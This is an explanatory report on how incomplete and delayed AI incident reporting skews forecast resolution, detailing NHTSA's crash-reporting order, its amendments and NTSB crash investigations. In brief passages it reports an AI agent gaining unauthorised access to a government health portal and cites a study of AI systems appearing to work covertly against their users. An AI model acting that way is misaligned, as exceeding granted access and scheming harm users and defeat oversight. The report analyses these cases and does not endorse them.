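# How the investigation and disclosure of AI incidents limits what AI risk forecasts can settle

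## How a forecast about an AI failure gets its answer

Forecasters publish probabilities for AI failures, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or an AI agent breaking into a government's computers by a given date. When the date comes, somebody has to decide whether the failure happened. Nobody keeps a complete list of what AI systems do, so that person relies on what companies, regulators, courts and journalists have published. The forecast is therefore partly about whether the failure will happen and partly about whether it will be reported, and a good score does not show which part the forecaster got right.

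A forecast question can get the wrong answer simply because an incident is disclosed late. Suppose forecasters were asked whether an AI agent would gain unauthorised access to a government computer system by 31 August 2026. An OpenAI agent did so in June, when it got into an Australian Medicare portal, but the Australian government made this public only in late September, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Someone settling the question in early September would have found no published report of the break-in and, barring some other case, would have answered No.

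### Questions and scores

A forecasting question asks about the future and has a deadline. Its writers set *resolution criteria*, the rules for what counts as a Yes, and usually name a *resolution source*, the report, dataset or news outlet used to decide the answer. That decision is called the *resolution*. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved No fifteen days later. The site's users had put the chance at 1%.

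The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The Metaculus users did very well, scoring (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001; they would have scored 0.9801 if the answer had been Yes. But the question was about attribution, and although a billion-dollar disaster is hard to miss, an AI tool's part in the attack behind it could easily stay unknown or unproven until long after 2024. In that case, No would still be the correct answer under the question's wording, and 0.0001 the correct score.

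Forecasters usually average their scores over many questions, which reduces the effect of luck. Averaging doesn't correct for missing reports, because they nearly always turn a Yes into a No. Someone who gives low probabilities to everything will therefore look accurate in any field where failures seldom become public.

### From the event to the answer

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes late and knocks over a cyclist. That is the *occurrence*, which is a fact even if nobody learns of it. *Detection* happens when someone able to report the event learns that it happened and that an AI system was in use. The cyclist knows about the fall but may not know that software was driving. The taxi company has the sensor logs but has to notice the contact in them. *Attribution* happens when a company, investigator, court or news outlet names the AI system as a cause. It can fail even when everyone agrees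 on the facts, for instance if the police blame the cyclist's missing lights. *Classification* places the event in a category that a rule, database or question counts, and a crash that only bruises the cyclist's knee may be too minor to count. *Disclosure* is the publication of enough detail for an outsider to use. The person resolving the question can find the crash, match it to the criteria and answer Yes only after all of these steps.

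The steps do not always come in this order. A newspaper may report the event the next day, and a court may settle the cause three years later. The event counts toward a forecast only if every step is complete by the forecast's deadline. A long *reporting delay*, the time between an event and its appearance in the resolution source, can therefore have the same effect on the answer as no report at all.

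AI incidents are hard to detect partly because the evidence is spread across organizations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers may each hold some signs of an incident, but none sees them all. It cites work by Yan and others on generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors would have missed many of its own failures, or learned of them later.

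Classification leaves out some events because definitions of an AI incident differ, so people who agree on every detail of an event can still disagree about whether it counts. A driverless car running a red light without hitting anyone can count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mostly from news articles, because its definition includes "near harm". The same event falls outside the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", because both require actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, is narrower still. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a developer's loss of control over a model meets that part of the law's definition only if it causes death or bodily injury.

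*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. In the terms above, the recording, reporting and pick-up filters belong to disclosure, and scope is classification. Biases at the filters multiply, so an event that is slightly unlikely to pass each one is very unlikely to reach the database.

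Mengesha and colleagues expect AI incidents to come to light when they are sudden, dramatic and plainly the work of AI, and when the victims are articulate English speakers with money and a regulator on their side. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal automated-vehicle collision that a regulator investigates. They give middling odds to algorithmic bias that surfaces through lawsuits, and to terrorism-related incidents, which governments may suppress for national security reasons. They consider slow, diffuse harm the least likely to come to light. Their hypothetical example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

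They attach no pass rates to the six filters, so this is an informed ranking rather than a measurement. Others who work with the same kind of data see the same tilt. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies told their investors about such risks, lists among its limitations that media-based databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking organisations. A forecast question about a fatal robotaxi crash in an American city will therefore probably resolve according to what happened, while one about biased credit scoring abroad will probably resolve No whether or not the lenders' software is biased.

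### One hundred invented events

Suppose that 100 failures of some kind occur in a year and that people able to report them detect 80. In 40 of those 80, somebody names the AI system as a cause. Companies, regulators or reporters publish 28 of those 40 before the deadline. Assume that all 28 fit the question's category. The *recording probability*, or q, is the chance that an event that occurred appears in the resolution source, attributed to AI, by the deadline. Here q is 28%. The pass rates at the three steps are 80%, 50% and 70%, so no step loses more than half of the events that reach it, but together they lose 72 of the 100.

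An outsider sees only the 28 published failures. A second world with 35 failures and much better reporting, so that q is 80%, would also have 28 published failures, since 35 × 0.8 = 28. The first world has almost three times as many failures, but an outsider can't discover this by counting more carefully, because the count gives only the product of two unknown numbers, the total number of failures and q.

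Trends are not much more reliable. If the count rises from 28 to 56 the next year, failures may have doubled, or journalists may have started paying attention to them. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. In the AI Incident Database, they found 2 cases from 2024 and 17 from 2025. In the OECD's incident monitor, which also draws on news reports, they found 8 from 2024 and 55 from 2025.

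They also estimated *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could happen. They put the number of people in the US using chatbots for emotional support at about 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. That increase of roughly 40% is far too small to explain a sevenfold rise in cases. Either the replies got worse or people got better at noticing and reporting failures, and probably both happened to some extent. Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "escalating", but they have low to medium confidence in the harm figures, partly because the small 2024 count probably reflects how few people were looking. Their caution seems right, and the counts seem too weak to support the label.

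More news articles will not settle a case like that. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to work covertly against their users, has the same limitation. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can work out how much higher without the developers' monitoring data.

### Why driving is the best-documented case

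Road vehicles come closest to having a full record. The standards body SAE's scale sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *Level 2 driver assistance*, which carmakers have fitted to millions of vehicles, steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. An *automated driving system* (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5 and does the whole driving task under set conditions, for instance within one part of a city. After a Level 2 crash, the manufacturer can always point to the human who should have been watching, whereas a robotaxi with an ADS may have no human driver to blame.

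In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order), which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving either kind of system. NHTSA posts the reports for download in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with some redactions, and updates them monthly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a road-safety research body, told NHTSA in a 2026 comment that this is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Nothing similar covers chatbots or office agents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

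Compulsory reporting can capture far more incidents than news-based records do. Mengesha and colleagues searched the news-based AI Incident Database for US automated-vehicle incidents involving injury or property damage and found four entries for 2024 and four for 2025. NHTSA's compulsory reports covered 526 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 975 in 2025. A database entry can cover several events, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Even so, the database count did not change between the two years, while the NHTSA count rose by 85%.

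Driving also has a usable measure of exposure, which is miles driven. Companies do not have to report their mileage to NHTSA, but Mengesha and colleagues use industry figures to estimate that automated vehicles drove 78 million miles in the US in 2024 and 156 million in 2025. This gives about 6.7 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 6.3 in 2025, which they read as an improvement. The drop is small enough to doubt, because the two rates could be equal within their margins of error for mileage, and in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, which could also lower the reported rate. Even so, the driving data allow a comparison of incident rates, which the chatbot data do not.

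Two federal bodies produce much of the public evidence about these crashes, and their powers differ. NHTSA, a regulator within the Department of Transportation, oversees recalls of vehicles with safety defects. Federal law also lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains. NHTSA issued the General Order under this power to get early warning and pick out crashes worth a closer look.

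The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, an accident may expose faults in the department's own rules, and an investigator inside the department could hardly be objective about them. The Board issues a finding of *probable cause*, its formal statement of why the accident happened, and usually adds safety recommendations. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* that the Board has no authority to make anyone carry out these recommendations. The NTSB says it investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only "significant events" on the highways, so most crashes involving automation will never receive a probable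 cause finding.

The choice of resolution source therefore changes the odds of a Yes. If a question is about whether a crash appears in NHTSA's data, attribution hardly matters, because a company must file within days or weeks of learning about a reportable crash, whether or not it accepts the allegations. If a question is about whether the automation caused a death, and it resolves on the Board's finding, forecasters also have to predict whether the Board will investigate and whether it will finish before the deadline.

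## What the US crash-reporting order counts

The General Order requires crashes to be reported regardless of who was at fault. If a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi hard enough to set off an air bag, the robotaxi's operator has to report the crash, just as it would if its own software had run the light. NHTSA's data therefore cover crashes that happened while automation was on, or shortly after it went off, and that met a threshold of harm. NHTSA has changed that threshold since 2021, so the count can fall even if the roads get no safer.

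### From a crash to a published report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, binds only companies that NHTSA has named and served with a copy. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), there are 106 of them. They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. Drivers, dealers and unlisted companies have no duty to report. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

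The order defines a *crash* as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. An automated car can be part of a crash without touching anything. For example, if it brakes hard and the van behind swerves into a lamp post, an allegation that the braking contributed is enough to make the car part of that crash. Near misses don't count, so if a robotaxi runs a red light and no crash results, the incident isn't in the data.

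A company must report a crash once it has *notice* of it, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Notice can be a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. NHTSA requires this because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Notice is how crashes are detected for this record, so a company doesn't report crashes it never hears about.

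The system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A crash can therefore count if the driver switches off Level 2 driver assistance and hits a wall 20 seconds later. It can also count if the driver tried to switch the system on during those 30 seconds and failed. NHTSA defends the long window because it covers handovers between system and driver, and cases where the driver is confused about which of them is in control.

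A Level 2 crash counts if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital for treatment or set off an air bag, in any of the vehicles involved. It also counts if a vehicle struck a *vulnerable road user*, meaning a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else who was not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. A crash involving a vehicle with an ADS counts on the same grounds, and also if any vehicle needs a tow truck afterwards. The company must file a report within five calendar days of receiving notice of any of these crashes.

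Companies must also report many ADS crashes with none of these harms, but they have until the 15th of the following month to do so. These crashes count if the company reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. A crash with less damage counts only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. For example, a company must report a robotaxi that scratches a bollard, however minor the damage, but not one that another driver nudges at a traffic light, unless it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. NHTSA designed these limits to filter out many cases where someone else drives into a stationary vehicle. They also filter out some minor injuries. If the nudge gives a passenger a stiff neck but the passenger doesn't go to hospital, the injury doesn't make the crash reportable.

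Companies must update a five-day report if they receive materially new information about any of nine items, such as the worst injury alleged or whether the system was on, but they don't have to look for such information. The 2025 order doesn't require updates to the monthly reports on minor ADS crashes.

NHTSA's monthly data files give the month of each crash but not the day, and they can lag well behind the crashes. If a robotaxi scratches a bollard on 1 March and its operator learns of it that day, the report is due 45 days later, on 15 April, and the public can't see it until the next batch of data is released. If forecasters count a year's crashes from the file available on 31 December, they will miss most of December's minor ADS crashes.

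### How the order changed in 2023 and 2025

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued that August, moved reporting to a new website but did not change the criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) followed in April 2023. In the table, the deadlines for serious crashes are counted from notice of the crash, and "only" means the crash involved none of the other listed harms.

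| | 2021 order | 2023 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 12 August 2021 (first issued 29 June) | 15 May 2023 | 16 June 2025 |
| Death or hospital treatment | One day, then an update on day ten | One day, then an update on day ten | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | One day if involved, then an update on day ten | One day if involved, then an update on day ten | Five days if struck |
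| Air bag only | One day, then an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | One day, then an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | One day, then an update on day ten | Five days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, with no damage threshold | Monthly, with no damage threshold | Monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
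| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | Each reports, unless it knows only from another company's report and has nothing to add | One reports, unless another has materially different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Company files a nil report | Company files a nil report | No report |

The 2023 amendment mostly changed how quickly companies had to report crashes. It added crashes that involved a failed attempt to switch a system on, but otherwise hardly changed which crashes counted. The 2025 amendment removed whole groups of crashes from the data, and some of the removals are easy to miss. For example, a pedestrian used to count as involved in a crash if they influenced how someone drove, such as by stepping off the kerb and making a car brake. Since June 2025, a pedestrian counts only if a vehicle hits them.

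NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* for the 2026 renewal explains several of the changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's follow-up often began several days later. In particularly noteworthy cases, most companies contacted the agency directly anyway. Duplicate reports added little to investigations and sometimes confused staff who did not realise they already knew about the crash. In NHTSA's experience with thousands of reports, minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on.

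These reasons make sense for a regulator that uses the reports to decide what to investigate. NHTSA expects three-quarters of the reports to take an analyst only about 15 minutes each. But a forecaster needs a series that counts the same thing every year, and the 2025 amendment changed what is counted.

### The 2026 renewal

The order lasts three years from its issue on 24 April 2025, but NHTSA also needs a separate, time-limited approval to collect the information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve a federal agency's demands for information, and nobody has to answer a demand that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last gave the crash reports a three-year approval on 6 March 2023.

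On 4 March 2026, two days before the three-year approval was due to expire, NHTSA announced that it would seek an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection and invited comments for 60 days. In its next notice, on 26 May, it requested the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection. NHTSA did not explain the new wording, but the approval had probably expired in the meantime. The supporting statement still opens by calling the request an extension of a current approval, which contradicts the May notice. In principle, a lapse gives companies a defence for not reporting, which could lower the count without any change in crashes, but NHTSA mentions no company that used this defence.

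The May notice opened another 30 days of comments, this time to OMB, which had not yet decided whether to grant approval. NHTSA was also still planning a permanent rule to replace the order but had not proposed one. Anyone writing a question that depends on these data after June 2026 should first check OMB's decision (control number 2127-0754) and the status of the rule (number 2127-AM63), because a new rule could change any of the thresholds again.

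NHTSA received fourteen comments on the March notice, four of them from one person, and most supported renewal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It does not oppose data collection and would support a single national system that replaced state and local reporting. Its main complaint is about scale. Level 2 systems were in over a quarter of 2021 models, and by 2025 roughly half of new vehicles offered one type of Level 2 system. Companies have to check every crash they hear about, including the many that turn out not to be reportable. The Alliance argues that a scheme covering so much of the market should go through formal rulemaking. It asked NHTSA to drop Level 2, exclude minor damage, shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in an international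 regulation, and count the reporting deadline in business days.

Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing and consumer advocacy non-profit, wanted the order renewed for three years and made stricter. In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 adults, 89% said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles to regulators. It objected that companies can redact the description of a crash on a public road. It also thinks the notice rule rewards companies for not knowing about crashes, because a carmaker that could receive crash data from its cars may never have to file a report if it hasn't set up its systems to receive that data. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require any company with the technical means to detect these crashes to find and report them.

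NHTSA kept the order as it was. It gave a strong answer to the Alliance, which had argued that carmakers' existing early-warning reports and drivers' complaints would fill the gap on Level 2. NHTSA points out that the early-warning reports arrive quarterly, depend on someone making a claim or alleging a defect, and do not show whether the vehicle had automation. It also says the Level 2 crash reports have informed numerous investigations. Its answer to Consumer Reports is weaker. NHTSA correctly notes that a company can receive notice of a crash from any source, not just the car's data link, but this does not address crashes that no source brings to the company's attention.

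The Alliance also points out that a light knock to a vehicle covered in sensors can easily cost more than the $1,000 threshold to repair. Forecasters should therefore expect the number of reportable ADS crashes to depend partly on the price of sensors and labour, and on how high a company estimates the repair bill before receiving it.

### NHTSA's warnings about its own data

The reports include neither fleet size nor mileage, so the published figures are not adjusted for exposure. NHTSA warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles over many more miles. Some commenters in 2026 asked NHTSA to add mileage. It refused, saying the order is an early-warning tool and not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. NHTSA can still demand mileage from a company it is investigating.

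One crash can also produce several reports, so counting reports can overcount crashes. A company may file an initial report and then updates, and a second company may report the same crash if it has different information. NHTSA adds a field called Same Incident ID so that users can group these reports, but it cautions that the field may be missing or wrong when a company has omitted or mistyped details such as the vehicle's identification number. In its 2026 paperwork, NHTSA expected 9,574 reports a year, of which 445 would be updates. The other 9,129 would be initial reports, some of which could describe the same crash.

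NHTSA's estimate for ADS crashes looks too high to use as a starting point for forecasts. The agency expects 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, more than five times the 975 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the data for 2025, and it gives no growth rate that would explain the difference. It made the estimate to work out the cost of the paperwork, and erring on the high side does little harm for that purpose.

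Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also reported Level 2 systems as ADS, while others reported ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the entries. The answer to a forecasting question about robotaxi crashes could therefore include crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance, and it could change when a company corrects an old report.

When NHTSA changed the order, it also changed how it sorts crashes in its charts. It used to identify ADS crashes by a field recording whether the vehicle was equipped with an ADS. It now uses the system that the company reports as engaged before the crash. If a prototype robotaxi crashes while its test driver is using only Level 2 assistance, the crash now goes in the Level 2 chart, but it could have been counted as an ADS crash under the old method. The charts also leave out reports whose latest version lists the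 engaged system as unknown. Totals from a 2024 chart and a 2026 chart are therefore based on different definitions and different reporting rules.

NHTSA keeps reports from before 16 June 2025 in a separate archive, which makes the break easier to see. But the guide to the data fields released with the first files under the new order still described the 2023 version.

### One question under two orders

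Suppose that in March 2025, while the 2023 order was in force, someone wrote this question: "Will companies submit more than 1,000 crash reports under the General Order for crashes between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026?" The 2025 order governs that whole period. The table shows a hypothetical year with 1,000 crashes of five kinds, in which no new information emerges after a crash is first reported. It excludes nil reports.

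| Invented crash | Crashes | Reports under 2023 order | Reports under 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car bumps a stopped robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and no injuries | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| A Level 2 car hits a guardrail and needs a tow truck, but no air bag opens and nobody goes to hospital | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| A Level 2 car brakes for a pedestrian and misses them, but the car behind runs into it and causes minor damage | 20 | 40 | 0 |
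| A robotaxi strikes a cyclist, and its manufacturer, software developer and operator all learn of the crash independently | 40 | 240 | 40 |
| A robotaxi scrapes a bollard, causing $200 of damage | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,220** | **530** |

Under the 2023 order, three companies each filed a report within a day and an update on the tenth day, making six reports for one crash. The 2025 order requires one report per crash, so all 40 cyclist crashes stay in the data but produce 40 reports instead of 240.

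A forecaster who correctly predicted all 1,000 crashes but assumed the reporting rules would stay the same would have expected 1,220 reports and might have given Yes a 99% chance. With 530 reports, the question resolves No, and the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.9801, almost the worst possible. A forecaster who wrongly expected the roads to become much safer would have predicted No and scored well.

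Counting crashes instead of reports would have solved only part of the problem. Of the 690 missing reports, 220 were duplicates or updates, and the other 470 were for crashes that no longer had to be reported at all. It would be safer to base a forecast question on reports grouped by Same Incident ID, and to count only crashes with a death, hospital treatment or an air bag deployment, because all three versions of the order cover those. However, the count would be smaller, so chance would affect it more.

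The same problem affects the small fall in the ADS incident rate that Mengesha and colleagues found between 2024 and 2025. The 2023 order covered the first 166 days of 2025, and the 2025 order covered the other 199. At the 2024 rate, the mileage they estimate for 2025 would have produced about 1,052 incidents, 77 more than the data contain. If the new rules excluded 77 low-cost crashes across all US robotaxi fleets between mid-June and December, the change in the order accounts for the whole fall.

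## How a company learns that its system was in a crash

The General Order requires a company to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so a crash that the company never hears about stays out of NHTSA's data. This seldom matters for robotaxis, because an operator soon finds out when one of its own cars is damaged or fails to return. It matters much more for privately owned cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which the manufacturer may have sold years earlier.

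### The routes to notice

After a Level 2 crash, the manufacturer has to learn both that the car crashed and that the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Many sources can establish only that there was a crash. Police and insurers often can't tell from the wreck whether software was steering. The driver may know, but may have died, forgotten or be unwilling to say. A lawsuit usually alleges both facts, but it may arrive months or years later, and a news story often depends on what the police tell reporters. *Telematics*, the wireless transmission of data from a car to its manufacturer, could supply both facts within minutes if the manufacturer has designed it to.

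NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) includes Ford's account to federal investigators of how it learns of incidents. At least 92% of the incidents that Ford considers come through its insurance service business, American Road Services Company. The others come from telematics, complaints to NHTSA, and staff who watch the news and social media. Ford sets most of these incidents aside because BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, was not in use. Only 8–14% look relevant enough to investigate further.

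### Two fatal crashes that Ford heard about late

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera checks whether they are looking at the road. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in this mode ran into the back of a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph, and the crash killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai at about 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where roadworks had reduced the limit to 45 mph. The Hyundai's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help, and the crash killed the drivers of both the Hyundai and the Toyota. Neither Mach-E recorded any braking or swerving before impact, by the driver or by the car. The NTSB attributed both crashes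 mainly to inattentive drivers who relied too much on the automation.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days after it happened, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. It obtained the police report and reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, meeting the one-day deadline then in force. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash 32 days after it happened. A state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the Board had any experience with BlueCruise, and the NTSB then contacted Ford for details.

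Ford might eventually have learned of either crash from an insurance claim or a lawsuit, but probably not sooner than it did. Suppose forecasters had been asked how many people would die in Mach-E crashes with BlueCruise on in the first three months of 2024, and the question was resolved using the reports Ford had filed by 31 March. The answer would have been one, although at least three people had died.

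### What the cars recorded

Each Mach-E had several recorders. Some stored data in the car, where investigators had to retrieve them, and others transmitted data to Ford.

| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Air bag module, stored in the car | Last 5 seconds: speed, no braking, emergency braking enabled but not triggered | The same |
| Driver-monitoring module, stored in the car | Last 5 seconds: driver looking mostly at the central screen | Last 5 seconds: driver apparently facing the road, with an object in her hand |
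| BlueCruise module, stored in the car | Nothing | Last 2 seconds: hands-free mode on, stationary vehicle registered 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Telematics on general driving | Ended about 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematics on driver alerts | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency call | No sign of a call | Began 2 seconds after impact and connected about 7 minutes later |

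Neither of Ford's telematics programmes captured an impact. Ford had built them to evaluate BlueCruise, and they did not transmit whether an air bag had gone off. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep using it. The emergency call feature is off by default and needs a paired phone.

After the Philadelphia crash, the emergency call system sent Ford data about the crash, but nothing about BlueCruise. The last driver-alert sample showed hands-free mode 23 seconds before impact, within the order's 30-second window. Matching this sample to the crash data would have identified a reportable crash without help from the police. However, Ford normally removes identifying details from its BlueCruise data, and it had no system designed to look for such matches.

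The data stored in the cars were also hard to retrieve. Ford had to extract and decrypt much of the data, and it needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the local police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. Both drivers had told the police that the car was driving itself or that BlueCruise was engaged, but if a driver had died or kept quiet, the police would have had much less evidence. The NTSB also could not explain why the San Antonio car's BlueCruise module had recorded nothing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived.

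US rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, though they set standards for *event data recorders*, which store data such as speed and braking around a crash. In 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add data about automation. It planned to consider adding such data, then dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new car models to capture the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems, and it extended this to all new cars by July 2024.

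### Where manufacturers' reports come from

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford had learned of the incident.

| How Ford learned of the incident | July 2021 – May 2024 | June 2024 – December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
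| Ford's social media search | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear from the data | 6 | 5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **18** |

Of the two telematics entries, one was for a pickup truck that Ford was using to test a system under development. The other lists telematics as the source, but according to its description, the driver told Ford. Unless some of the 11 unclear cases began with telematics, Ford's connected cars may not have alerted it to any reportable crash by a customer in four and a half years.

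Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of those from all manufacturers. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, eight filed between 10 and 31, and nine filed fewer than 10. Telematics was the source of about 74% of all reports, and Tesla filed 95% of those. Complaints and claims accounted for about 12% of all reports, and media, field reports, law enforcement and testing for less than 3% each. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports, and these figures put its share of the other manufacturers' reports at only about a quarter.

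Level 2 systems are common outside Tesla. The NTSB cites an industry study of nine other manufacturers in which 54% of 2023 models had lane centring and 68% had adaptive cruise control, the two functions that make up a Level 2 system. The NTSB accepts that differences between the systems may affect how often they crash, but considers the gap in reports too large for that to be the only reason. It concludes that NHTSA's data probably don't show the full extent of Level 2 crashes. The evidence supports that conclusion but provides no estimate of how many crashes are missing.

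### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's criteria. It also asked NHTSA to require event data recorders in these cars to store whether the system was available and engaged, whether an attempt to activate it failed, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. When it announced its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with the order. But the order requires a company to report only the crashes it has notice of, so a company can comply fully and still leave most of its crashes unreported.

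In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days, by 13 July. Its recommendations to Ford cover driver monitoring, emergency braking and speed limits, but not improvements to Ford's crash notification. Six weeks after the letters, NHTSA asked to continue its crash-reporting order with the same notice rule.

Even if NHTSA accepted both recommendations, they would apply only to new cars, so detection would improve slowly as owners replaced the millions of older cars on the road.

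### Which Tesla crashes transmit data

Tesla's telematics detects far more crashes than Ford's, but it still misses some. NHTSA described the gaps in April 2024, when it closed a long investigation into whether Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, kept drivers attentive enough. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag, a seat belt pre-tensioner or the explosive device that lifts the bonnet to protect pedestrians. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, so it may be unable to send data after a very violent crash. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had not learned about through telematics.

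NHTSA noted that air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. This figure doesn't show what share of reportable crashes Tesla misses, because it covers all kinds of vehicle, and many of the other 82% are minor collisions that a manufacturer would not have to report under the order for a Level 2 car. Seat belt pre-tensioners can also fire without an air bag. The gap in detection matters most for crashes that must be reported but set off neither device, such as one in which the car hits a cyclist at low speed.

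NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), also shows that the older reporting channels would have caught few crashes. It counts 467 crashes relevant to the investigation, after the agency set aside 489 others. Drivers' complaints to NHTSA covered 12 of the 467 and manufacturers' routine early-warning reports covered 10, which is less than 5% of the total even if no crash appeared in both. Reports under the General Order and the media together covered 421. This is strong evidence against the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's claim that the older channels could replace Level 2 crash reports.

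Even when a company learned of a crash, there was not always enough information to classify it. Of the 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside, 131 were indeterminate, so nobody could tell whether they should have been set aside.

### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's data have also arrived late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into the delays, its standard review of whether a company is meeting legal requirements (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*). NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 Tesla reports, many of them for crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many in a single batch and others over time. It told NHTSA that a problem with its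 data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

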